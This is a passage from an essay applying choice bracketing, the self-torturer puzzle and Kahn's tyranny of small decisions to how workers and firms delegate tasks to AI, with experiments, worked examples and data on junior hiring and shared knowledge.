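In one of them, students bought imaginary apples and oranges, sometimes with two separate budgets. Their pay in dollars was two fifths of (√apples + √oranges)², counting the fruit from both budgets. This formula rewarded a balanced basket, and the students had a table of what every basket would earn, so their own tastes didn't matter.

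In one task, the first budget was 8 tokens, with apples at 2 tokens and oranges at 1. The second was 24 tokens, with both fruits at 2. A narrow bracketer picks the best basket for each budget separately, buying 1 apple and 6 oranges with the first and 6 of each with the second. The total of 7 apples and 12 oranges earns $14.93. A broad bracketer spends the whole first budget on oranges, because they are cheaper there, then buys 10 apples and 2 oranges with the second. She ends up with 10 of each and earns $16.

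Ellis and Freeman ran similar experiments on investing in risky assets and on dividing money between strangers. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants and broad bracketing 13%, while 6% fell in between. These figures adjust for how precise each model's predictions are. Without that adjustment, 40–43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, so many followed neither rule closely.

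Failing to look at the other choice doesn't fully explain narrow bracketing. In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman encouraged participants to examine both parts of a decision. More people did, but this had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had all the information they needed to combine the choices and still didn't combine them.

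### Showing workers the total

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, tested whether people accept work differently when they see the total. They hired online workers to decode sequences of letters, a tedious task, and asked how much extra pay they would want for doing 30 sequences instead of 15. One group read that they could do "15 extra sequences", with the required 15 mentioned at the top of the same page. The other group chose between 15 and 30 sequences in total.

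In one scenario, the group that saw the extra work asked for $2.07 on average and the group that saw the total asked for $2.88, although the work and the pay were identical. To work out the totals, the first group only had to add 15 to 15 and add a $2 fee to the payments on offer.

A third group had no required strings and asked for $2.31 to do 15. People tire, so if workers had taken their required strings into account, they should have asked for more than this group to do another 15. They asked for slightly less, although the difference was only weakly significant.

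Fallucchi and Kaufmann also tried a smaller reminder. When they described the extra strings as coming "after" the required ones, the average rose from $2.70 to $2.96 in one scenario, but this increase was again only weakly significant. Mentioning the other work may help a little, but adding up the total for people seems to help more.

Unlike these workers, who were taking on tasks, the analyst is giving them away, but each one leaves her with some output to review, and she takes on this reviewing in small pieces. Anthropic's estimate of how long some teams would need to read everything Claude produced is a total of such reviewing. If she is like the online workers, she will agree more readily to another half-hour of reviewing than to an increase in her weekly total from nine and a half hours to ten.

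### Ten handovers with known costs

Suppose the analyst is considering handing ten weekly tasks to AI. Each would save her two hours and take half an hour to oversee, so on its own it gains her 1.5 hours. But the tasks share figures, so she has to reconcile every pair of tasks that AI does, which takes 24 minutes (0.4 hours) per pair. She knows all of this.

With n handovers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so her real gain is 1.5n − 0.2n(n − 1) hours a week.

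| Handovers | Gain if she judges each alone | Real gain | Real gain per delegated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 6 hours | 3.6 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 8 | 12 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.1 hours |
| 9 | 13.5 hours | −0.9 hours | −0.1 hours |
| 10 | 15 hours | −3 hours | −0.3 hours |

As a narrow bracketer, she judges each handover as if it were the only one. A single delegated task wouldn't need reconciling with any others, so each handover seems to save 1.5 hours. She approves all ten, expecting to save 15 hours, but ends up working three hours longer than before.

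She could have avoided this while still deciding on one handover at a time, if each decision had taken the earlier ones into account. She would have stopped at four, because the fifth saves 1.5 hours but creates four new pairs, which together take 1.6 hours.

A meliorator would instead stop at eight or nine handovers, because a delegated task still gains her 0.1 hours after eight but loses her 0.1 after nine. She notices how crowded her week has become, because it affects what the tasks now yield, but she overlooks how much the next handover will add to the crowding.

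Read and colleagues meant bracketing as an umbrella term, and it can be stretched to cover melioration, but it is more useful to keep the two apart because they lead to different mistakes. In Herrnstein's two-key game, a meliorator would press the tempting key every time, while a narrow bracketer who knew the rules would never press it, since even a single press loses more time than it saves. By contrast, a narrow bracketer would make all ten of the analyst's handovers, because each would be worthwhile if it were the only one.

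The remedies also differ. A meliorator needs to learn about an effect she has missed, as the players who received hints did. A narrow bracketer already knows the effects but needs someone to add them up.

Pure narrow bracketing is most plausible if the analyst approves all ten handovers in one afternoon, before she feels any of the costs. If she spread them over a year, she would probably notice by the ninth that her week was getting longer. Real costs are also less precise than 24 minutes a pair, so she might not be able to say exactly where she should have stopped.

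### Would a monthly statement change how much people delegate?

None of these bracketing experiments involved AI. They make it likely that many people judge AI one task at a time, but they don't show how many do, or whether firms do too. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An employer could send a random half of its staff a monthly statement of how many tasks they had delegated and how long they had spent overseeing them, then compare what the two halves delegate next.

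The statement would have to show what was lost through the handovers as well as how many there were. A count alone may help as little as the unexplained arrow did in Herrnstein's money-machine experiment. A person or company that sees a high total may also be pleased with it, as Anthropic seems to be with Claude's share of its code.

Ellis and Freeman describe a 1997 experiment in which Gneezy and Potters found that people put less money into a risky asset when they decided and saw returns every period than when they had to decide for three periods at once. *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* points out that classic studies like this one changed two things together: how many choices people made at a time and whether they saw the results pooled. An employer who both asks staff to plan a month's delegation in one sitting and sends them statements wouldn't know which made the difference.

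### When judging each task alone is sensible

If the analyst's tasks were unrelated, she would have no pairs to reconcile, and ten handovers would save her 15 hours, as she expected. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove more generally that narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices, whatever the options, only if the value of two things together is always the sum of their separate values. So an analyst who delegates formatting a table and translating an email can safely judge the two separately.

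Narrow bracketing also saves effort. Ten tasks can be divided between a person and an AI in 1,024 ways, and a hundred tasks in more ways than anyone could compare. Saving effort does not justify narrow bracketing by Fallucchi and Kaufmann's workers, who had only two very simple sums to do. The analyst has a better justification, because bracketing broadly would mean keeping track of 45 pairs.

A narrow bracket can also help with self-control. Suppose the analyst wants to keep her skill at checking and decides to check five figures by hand every morning. If she skips a morning, she has missed her target. With a target of 100 a month, she could put the work off for three weeks and tell herself each day that she would catch up. Ellis and Freeman cite Galperti (2019), who showed that separate budgets can be a sensible defence against the pull of immediate rewards.

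Daily targets have drawbacks, though. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* cites a 1997 study by Camerer and colleagues, who found that New York taxi drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if aiming for the same sum every day. They could have earned more in less time by working longer on good days and going home early on bad ones.

Considering choices together can also cause mistakes. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification bias*, studied why people pick more variety when they choose several things at once than when they choose them one by one. One reason they give is that people treat long intervals as if they were short, so they may expect to tire of a favourite sooner than they will. An analyst who plans a quarter's delegation in advance might likewise spread it evenly across her tasks because that looks reasonable, even if she would do better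 to delegate some tasks entirely and others not at all.

Adding up the handovers can also lead to more delegation. Suppose learning to use the system takes ten hours, and each task she delegates then saves three hours over the year. No single handover would save enough time to justify the learning, so a narrow bracketer never starts, even though ten handovers would save 30 hours.

The analyst could group the tasks that share figures, such as everything that goes into the board report, and judge the rest one by one. That way she would consider related tasks together without reconsidering her whole job each time. Grouping may also make the adding-up come more naturally. In *Choice Bracketing*, Hunter found in two experiments that people can be more inclined to consider choices together when they associate them with each other.

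## The intrapersonal sorites

When the analyst judged ten handovers with known costs, she could have added up those costs and seen that she should stop at four. In an *intrapersonal sorites*, one person prefers each step to the one before it, even with all the earlier steps in view, yet prefers the start to the end, so adding up does not reveal a place to stop.

The name comes from an ancient paradox about heaps. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap. If we repeat this often enough, we have to conclude that five grains make a heap, which is false. Philosophers widely agree that the claim about one grain must fail somewhere, but nobody can say where. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, describes two explanations. Our use of the word "heap" may never have fixed an exact boundary,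 or there may be one that we don't know.

### Quinn's dial

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that runs an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0, which is off, to 1,000. At the start of each week he can try out any settings he likes, and then the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it back. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, but at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0.

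The puzzle rests on four assumptions.

1. At every setting, he would rather stop at the next one, because it feels the same and he is $10,000 richer.
2. He would rather stay at 0 forever than end at 1,000.
3. He can stop whenever he wants, and he knows all of this from the beginning.
4. What he ought to do depends only on how well his options satisfy his own preferences.

The first two make his preferences *intransitive*. If someone with transitive preferences prefers B to A and C to B, they also prefer C to A. The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle instead. If he always takes the option he prefers, he advances every week and ends up in agony.

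Unlike a meliorator, who overlooks how his choices affect later payoffs, the self-torturer overlooks nothing, and he can remind himself every week what a setting of 1,000 feels like. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare him with a man with amnesia who forgets the earlier offers, expects no more of them and blames his pain on an old injury. This man accepts each offer and ends up just as badly off, but we would call him unlucky rather than irrational. The self-torturer's mistake must therefore have something to do with knowing that he is in a series.

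### Do neighbouring settings really feel the same?

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the first assumption contradicts the rest of the story. Building on work by Arntzenius and McCarthy, they suppose that the wearer repeatedly notes how each setting feels. At setting 10 the notes might read "no discomfort" 82% of the time and "slight discomfort" 18% of the time, and at setting 11, 81% and 19%. If these percentages never changed between neighbouring settings, they would be the same at 0 as at 1,000. At least one step must therefore make a difference, however small the increases in current.

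A person can miss such a difference when comparing two neighbouring settings directly. Chappell (2011) suggests an indirect comparison in the blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. If setting 3 feels worse than setting 1 but no different from setting 2, then setting 2 must be at least slightly worse than setting 1.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no step hurts. But Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the puzzle returns if every step hurts a little. Most people would accept a barely noticeable increase in pain for a large sum, and most would refuse lifelong agony for any amount of money.

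Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this version by how people simplify comparisons. If two options are nearly alike in one respect, people often ignore that respect and decide by the others. The self-torturer ignores the difference in pain between 400 and 401 and takes the money, but the difference between 0 and 1,000 is too large to ignore and decides his choice. The psychologist Amos Tversky used series like this to get experimental subjects to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When he told them what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

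The remedy is to compare every setting with a distant one. For example, the self-torturer might judge that setting 11, with its $110,000, is as good as staying at 0 and receiving $60,000. He might also be willing to pay $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749. Setting 11 is then worth $60,000 to him, and setting 749 minus $50,000. Because numerical values can't form a cycle, at least one setting must have the highest value, and he should stop at such a setting.

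Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this gives the wrong answer about single offers. They imagine Barry, whose back pain matches one of the dial's higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will never make another offer. It seems fine for him to accept. But if only the trade between pain and money at that level matters, and a self-torturer at that level ought to refuse the next step, then Barry ought to refuse too. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a solution should let people accept any single offer while requiring them to stop somewhere in the series. They call this condition *non-segmentation*.

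Barry's case is less decisive than it looks, because his pain lasts for years. Chappell notes that an increase in pain too small to notice at any moment may still add up to a large amount over its full duration. If so, Barry could be wrong to take the money, although few of us would see why.

Their other objection concerns risk. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the hundredth is as worthwhile as the first. Under standard rational choice theory, a person with stable preferences should therefore either smoke at every opportunity or never smoke. But someone who smokes a few and then quits also seems reasonable.

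Suppose each report the analyst leaves unread saves her an hour and has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error that ruins her reputation. Over 1,000 unread reports, the chance of ruin is 63%. If every hour is worth the same to her, and one hour is worth taking the risk once, then under the standard theory 1,000 hours are worth a 63% chance of ruin. If she rejects that trade, the theory implies that she should read even the first report. This may be better advice than Tenenbaum and Raffman allow. Few people know what a risk of one in 1,000 is worth to them, but most have a view about 63%, so the judgement about the total is easier to trust.

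### A best setting that nobody can find

Elson also defends the standard theory, but treats the puzzle as a sorites about which setting is best. In his model, the money adds 5 units of value per setting, while the burden of the pain grows by about a third with each one. The net value is highest at setting 10, at about 32 units, falls almost to zero by setting 15, and is negative at 16.

Real preferences aren't this exact, so the peak becomes a zone in which nobody can say whether the next step is still worth taking. "The next setting is always better" is then like "one grain never makes a difference" in being convincing in each case but false as a general claim. Someone who stops before the zone or goes past it has clearly done worse than he could have. Within the zone, no setting is clearly better than another, so he should simply pick one.

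Elson admits that he has set aside the version in which steps are truly imperceptible. His account also relies on the benefits and harms adding up to a total with a peak, which a defender of circular preferences would deny.

### Why keep to a plan?

Quinn accepts the circular preferences and advises the self-torturer to adopt a reasonable plan and keep to it. The self-torturer can choose a plan by comparing settings that are far apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes Erik Carlson's rule for this choice: stop at the highest setting in the series that the self-torturer prefers to every earlier one. If 300 meets this test and 350 does not, he stops at 300.

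But when he gets to 300, he would still rather be at 301. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind and stops at 26.

Portmore (2018), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that the best next step is not always the one a person ought to take. He imagines a man who has resolved to stop at 50. Portmore concedes that 51 would satisfy the man's preferences better, and that the man should take a pill if it would make him advance to 51 and stop there. But to choose to advance, the man would have to reconsider his resolution because of the temptation it was meant to defeat. Portmore thinks this is a bad way to respond to one's reasons, and that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding badly to their reasons.

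His main argument for keeping such resolutions is that doing so seems intuitively right. Anyone who doesn't share the intuition can ask why a decision made weeks ago should count against an option that is admittedly better now.

White raises the different problem of a self-torturer who never makes a plan, expects to stop in time and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no resolution but has still gone wrong. White's solution is that the self-torturer should act as if he had planned. He may advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable at the outset.

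White supports this with an everyday example. You promise to buy milk on the way home but go to the pub first, and the nearby shop closes. You can't excuse yourself by saying the other shop is out of your way, because you have to answer for the whole evening. In the same way, the self-torturer has to answer for going from 0 to 400, even if he only went from 399 to 400 this week.

Portmore objects that a plan the man never made has nothing to do with satisfying his preferences. If the man has no plan, Portmore requires him to form a resolution before he risks going too far. White's rule has a practical advantage for delegation, because hardly anyone starts using AI with a stopping point in mind.

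### Vague goals and circular preferences

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the self-torturer's difficulty to the vagueness of the goal, a life relatively free of pain. Writing a good book is also a vague goal. The writer has to work on many mornings, but she could skip any one of them and still finish. If she skips them all, she fails, and on this view her conduct as a whole is irrational even if each choice was acceptable. She is also allowed to work on a morning when something else would be slightly better, since otherwise she could never finish.

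White thinks this permission needs limits. If a nearby power plant is leaking radiation and you can write just as well at home, staying at your desk would help with the book, but it would be absurd. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't say enough about what distinguishes this case from the self-torturer's refusal to advance.

Another doubt is whether such goals are vague at all. Chappell (2016), in *Do we have Vague Projects?*, argues that they are graded, since we want less pain rather than more, and it would be odd to aim at some blurry level of "enough". Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, takes a middle position, arguing that it can be rational to care about some vague things for their own sake, such as truth, though perhaps not about pain unless pain is precise.

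In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, MacIntosh (2010) replies to Chrisoula Andreou, who used the self-torturer as a model of procrastination. In her account, people prefer one more indulgence each time, find the best stopping point vague, and regret the result. MacIntosh denies that it is irrational to have circular preferences or to choose by them. In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Andreou (2015) quotes him as saying that someone who really has such preferences should go all the way to setting 1,000, because each move leaves him better off than staying where he was.

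Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer has views about the whole series as well as about neighbouring pairs. If he could choose just once from all the settings, he would never pick the last. This seems right, and it matters because circular preferences don't rank any setting lowest. As Andreou notes, we can't say that 1,000 ranks far below 0 when a chain of preferred steps leads from 0 to 1,000. To say what is wrong with 1,000, we have to judge it by itself, as a terrible way to live.

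### The analyst's hundred steps

None of these philosophers is writing about AI, but the analyst's case can be put in their terms. Suppose she hands over her hundred weekly tasks one at a time, and each handover saves her 20 minutes a week. To set other problems aside, suppose also that she loses no skill and spends no time on oversight. Besides the time, she wants to be in charge of her work. She is in charge before she delegates anything, but once she has delegated all hundred tasks, she has 33 more free hours a week and only signs the reports, which she would hate. Yet no single handover seems to make the difference between being in charge and not.

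Real handovers fit this pattern less well than settings on a dial do, because they differ from one another in kind and she can usually tell which ones matter. Giving up all twenty decisions about what to report in June was one large step. She could see what she was losing, and she could object to the step without a theory of vagueness.

The puzzle fits better if she gives up those decisions a little at a time. The system might first place one minor figure in the appendix without asking her, then two, and eventually choose what the board sees. She gives up as much in total as she did in June, but no single step is large enough to refuse.

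She can also take tasks back, which the self-torturer can't. That makes going too far a much milder problem in early delegation than in Quinn's case, as long as she still knows how to do the work and her employer still gives her time for it.

AI also improves between her steps, so her options change. In January she may prefer no delegation to 80 tasks, in February 50 tasks to none, and in April 80 to 50. These preferences would be circular if she held them all at once, but she may have changed her mind because the system got better. To test for circularity, someone would have to ask her about all the levels at the same time, with the same system in mind.

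Information may still not be enough to resolve the puzzle. Even if she knows the total, loses no skill and is never short-sighted, "one more won't make a difference" can sound right each time. A monthly statement of her delegation level would show her how far she has gone, but not where to stop.

How she thinks about being in charge could also matter. Elson distinguishes goals that one either meets or misses from goals that one can meet partly. His example of the first kind is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. Once it is too late to finish the cairn before dark, the shepherd has no reason to carry another stone. If the analyst thinks of being in charge like this, she may hand over all her remaining decisions as soon as she believes she has lost it. But if being in charge comes in degrees, the decisions she still makes are worth keeping.

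Her answer may also depend on the comparison she makes. Andreou mentions Raffman's suggestion that two patches of colour can seem to belong to different categories when we judge them separately but to the same category when we judge them as a pair. Something similar could happen with delegation. If the analyst asks each week whether she is less in charge than the week before, she will probably always say no. But if she asks only whether she is in charge, she might at some point decide that she isn't.

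### What an arbitrary stopping point is worth

Suppose the analyst decides to keep at least 12 of the 20 decisions about what to report. She can't explain why the limit should be 12 rather than 11 or 13, and this may seem like a reason not to have one.

Elson's model shows why it isn't. Stopping anywhere from setting 8 to setting 12 yields at least 29 of the roughly 32 units available at the peak, while going on to 16 loses them all. Stopping near the peak therefore matters much more than finding it exactly. Elson compares the self-torturer to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. MacIntosh likewise thinks that a rational person who can't tell where best to stop will use a tie-breaker such as a coin toss.

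An arbitrary limit is hard to defend when it applies. In a busy week, the analyst can truthfully say that 11 would have been just as good. A limit based on a difference in kind may be easier to keep. She could decide that the system never chooses which numbers the board sees, and she would notice if she crossed that line. This rule would probably also stop her from delegating a few decisions that she could safely give up, but she may accept that to have a rule she can remember and explain.

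### When new information justifies moving it

A limit she can never change would be a poor one, since the system may become much better. Defenders of planning all allow for this in some way. Quinn holds that a reasonable plan binds if the person who made it correctly anticipated the facts. White's rule lapses when relevant circumstances change in ways the person could not reasonably have foreseen, and Portmore allows people to reconsider when something relevant has changed.

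By these standards, the analyst has no reason to move her limit just because another handover would save 20 minutes, since she knew that when she set it. Evidence that the system now catches errors it used to miss may be a good reason, if errors were her concern. But if she kept the decisions about the board because she wanted to make them herself, an improvement in the system gives her little reason to hand them over.

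She could also have foreseen in January that AI would improve, though not by how much, so it would be sensible to include a condition for delegating more in her plan. She might check every figure by hand until the system has matched her for three months on a sample she checks independently. If it passes, she delegates more because of a test she chose in advance, rather than because she is tired on a Friday.

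Changes in the analyst's own preferences are harder to judge. Portmore discusses an example of Andreou's in which a woman books a yoga retreat for spring break, expecting that she will otherwise want to work on her dissertation. When the time comes, she thinks carefully and ranks the dissertation higher. Portmore agrees that she may cancel, because her ranking has changed. The analyst could use the same argument to drop her limit after months of delegating. Under Portmore's principle, she could drop it whether she has learned something or her standards have slipped. Under White's rule, she might still have to keep the limit if she could have foreseen the slip.

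Revising the limit can also put her back in the same kind of series, if she lowers it in small steps from 12 decisions to 11 when a new model comes out, to 10 with the next model, and so on. She can guard against this by comparing each proposed limit with how she worked in January, as well as with her current limit.

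## The tyranny of small decisions

The self-torturer makes every choice himself and lives with all the results. In the *tyranny of small decisions*, the choices can belong to many people, each of whom may make only one. Together, the choices produce a large outcome that the same people would have rejected if asked. The economist Alfred Kahn described the problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), after Ithaca, New York, where his university is, lost its passenger trains.

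### The train to Ithaca

In the 1950s the railway was the only way to reach Ithaca in all weathers. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so when conditions were good, many people drove, flew or took the bus. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* recounts that the railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

A traveller who took the bus on a fine day made the right choice. One ticket would not affect whether the train ran next winter, so she only had to compare that day's bus with that day's train. The railway based its single long-term decision about the line on the sum of those daily choices, which did not reflect what people would pay to have a train available when snow closed the roads.

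Kahn made the general point that if a hundred consumers each choose x, the market may bring about X, which equals 100x, but it doesn't follow that those consumers would have voted for X. He thought a consumer could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". In the terms used for the analyst's case, X is unoffered and would have been unwelcome.

Kahn also proposed a test in which each resident asks himself how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the answer is more than he spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn believed that his own answer would be higher, but his only evidence was introspection. The test is also incomplete, because the pledges have to cover the cost of the line. If they don't, closing it was right even if people regretted it.

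A railway line can pass both parts of the test and still close. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, and each would pay up to $40 a year, fares included, to be sure of a train in a snowstorm. The line costs $300,000 a year to run. In a typical year people buy 5,000 tickets at $20, which brings in only $100,000, so the railway closes a line that is worth $400,000 to the town. It could charge $60 a ticket, but then many people would wait for the storm to pass. If everyone bought an annual pass for $30, the passes would cover the cost and each resident would be $10 better off than without the line. But if people without a pass could still buy a ticket on the day, each resident would save money by letting the neighbours buy the passes.

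### What makes small choices add up badly

One condition in Kahn's example is a high fixed cost, which makes a service expensive to run even when few people use it. When a daily train drops to three days a week, every dollar of fixed cost per train becomes $2.33, according to Railway Age's *Cutting Service Actually Costs More*. Pedestrian Observations' *Frequency-Ridership Spirals* (2019) estimates that a transit agency whose service cuts affect only a quarter of its workers has to cut service by 8% to reduce operating costs by 2%. The worse service then drives away more passengers.

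Another condition is that people value the service partly because it is available, but pay nothing for that availability on days when they don't use it. The loss must also be hard to reverse. If the railway could have reopened within a week of the first complaint, Ithaca would have lost very little.

Decline can begin well before a service closes. Living Economics describes how cars and planes made passenger trains less profitable, which made it harder for railways to attract investment and good managers. Trains got worse, and driving became the better choice for more people. Even when roads became congested, people might have kept driving because the trains were getting worse faster than the roads were.

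Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, extended Kahn's idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as owners converted hundreds of small tracts one after another. Nobody planned the overall loss, and Odum thinks the public would probably have voted for preservation, though he has no poll to support this. In the Florida Everglades, people added canals, roads and wells one at a time, and by 1982 it was unclear how anyone could reverse the damage.

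### Why it is neither a commons problem nor melioration

In the tragedy of the commons, herders share a pasture and each adds animals until the grass is gone. One herder who holds back doesn't save the pasture, just as one passenger doesn't save the train. But the pasture fails from overuse, so a limit on grazing would help the herders, whereas the railway has too few passengers and needs guaranteed demand.

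A meliorator harms herself through her own earlier choices and would gain by choosing differently, but Kahn's traveller may be making no mistake. Even if she understood the railway's accounts perfectly, she would still do best to take the bus on a fine day, because her choice does not affect whether the trains run. A hint about later losses helped some of Herrnstein's players, but it would not be enough for the travellers, who would also need a way to act together.

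### Human services and junior posts

The same thing could happen with AI wherever a human alternative depends on steady demand. Suppose a bank has a chatbot and a telephone line staffed by people. Customers ask the chatbot about their balance because it answers at once, but they want a person when someone empties their account. As calls become rarer, each one costs the bank more, and eventually it closes the line, even though no customer was wrong to use the chatbot. The bank could find out whether customers valued the line by offering it for a small monthly fee, much like Kahn's prepaid tickets.

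Junior posts may matter more, because they produce future experts. A trainee who drafts reports is slow at first, but in ten years she may be able to tell when the AI is wrong. If AI drafts more cheaply, the analyst's employer can sensibly hire no trainee this year and recruit experienced people from other firms later. If most firms do this, there will be too few experienced people to recruit, and training more will take years.

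Catrinescu has collected recent evidence on junior hiring. The most specific evidence comes from US payroll records, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed in 2026. In the occupations most exposed to generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. On the job site Indeed, entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%.

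Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD finds that the role of language models "appears to be limited". A general slowdown doesn't easily explain why youth employment weakened mainly in occupations exposed to AI, but something else could have hurt those occupations, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology. In one survey, the median US employer planned in spring 2026 to hire 5.6% more new graduates, after planning the previous autumn to hire 2.4% fewer.

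Even if AI is the cause, fewer junior posts might be a sensible adjustment to a world that needs fewer experts. More junior posts also would not guarantee that juniors become experts. In Catrinescu's model of a firm, the junior share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, but AI does a growing share of the work that would have taught juniors to use their judgement. The firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These figures rest on the assumption that only unassisted practice produces experts. If that is right, firms will notice the shortage of experts years after they could most easily have prevented it.

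### Shared knowledge

Programmers used to post their problems on the website Stack Overflow, where others answered them and anyone could read the answers. According to Catrinescu, the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models and accelerated after ChatGPT came out. A programmer who asks an AI instead gets a faster answer, but leaves no public answer for the next person to find. But many of the missing questions may have been repeats, so the loss of public knowledge is probably smaller than the drop in questions.

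*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models where this could lead. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. When people study their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that later generations inherit. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit her, so she ignores it when deciding how much to study. AI advises her only on her own case, which gives her less reason to study it.

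Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise it is. The next generation inherits X′, where

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

E is what the present generation adds by learning, and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and E is 5. X then stays at 5, because learning raises it to 10 and change halves it back to 5. If AI reduces E to 2.5, the next generation inherits about 4.3, and X would eventually settle at 3.9 if people kept learning that much. But studying one's own case is worth less when general knowledge is poorer, so people try less and X falls further.

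Whether general knowledge (X) falls to zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The model has a stable state with no general knowledge only if, when effort is low, a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than about 4%. In that case, more accurate AI makes collapse more likely, and above a certain accuracy collapse happens from any starting point. If people respond less strongly, AI reduces general knowledge but can't eliminate it. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as an example where learning is less sensitive to its reward.

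A response of more than 4% is very strong, and Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, objects that nobody has measured the actual response. Kallel also criticizes the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI generates some knowledge without human effort, and some general knowledge then survives even in the worst state. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model's generations never overlap and argues that including older people would change its results on stability. The model is therefore better evidence that collapse is possible than that it is likely.

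In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off in the long run. This implies a temporary ban to let knowledge recover, then a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI advice. Kallel considers this politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool what they know. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that better pooling always helps.

### Paying to make a product disappear

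Kahn could only guess how people would have voted. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. More than 1,000 US college students said how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if they quit alone and then if the researchers also asked the other participants at their university to quit. Finally, the students said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants to quit together. Some answers determined real offers, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

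| Answers from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment offered for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Users who said they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit if others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone, herself included, to quit. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Most non-users would also pay for everyone to quit, 83% of them for TikTok and 56% for Instagram. The paper points out that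 the usual measure of consumer welfare takes other people's use as given, so it would count both platforms as beneficial.

The participants were students, and only they would have quit. The two ways of asking also gave different results, especially for TikTok, where 60% of users valued its existence negatively but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Still, the experiment shows that heavy use is poor evidence that people are glad a product exists.

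This mechanism differs from Kahn's because growing use makes life worse for non-users even if no alternative closes. Both mechanisms could apply to AI. A programmer might use it because she fears falling behind her colleagues, yet prefer that none of them had it. To test this, researchers could ask programmers how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, first alone and then along with everyone else in their field. The answers might not reveal a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% wanted a world without it.

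### When small choices do better than a vote

Most small choices lead to good results overall. When people stopped buying typewriters, the factories closed, and few typists would have voted to keep them open. Small choices also use information that no central body has, such as whether a particular traveller is in a hurry today. Kahn claims only that the combined result of small choices is *not necessarily* what people would have voted for, so anyone who applies this to AI has to show that people would have paid enough to keep what they lost.

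Kahn also distrusted many large decisions. He later chaired the US Civil Aeronautics Board as it deregulated the airlines, and *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917–2010* describes his view that policies meant to improve markets often made things worse. *Markets, Mandarins, Mathematicians* cites the economist Srinivasan's argument that a correction that is ideal in theory may be worse than none, because governments make mistakes and give in to lobbying. Odum similarly worried that environmental agencies get caught up in their own red tape and leave decisions to lower levels by default.

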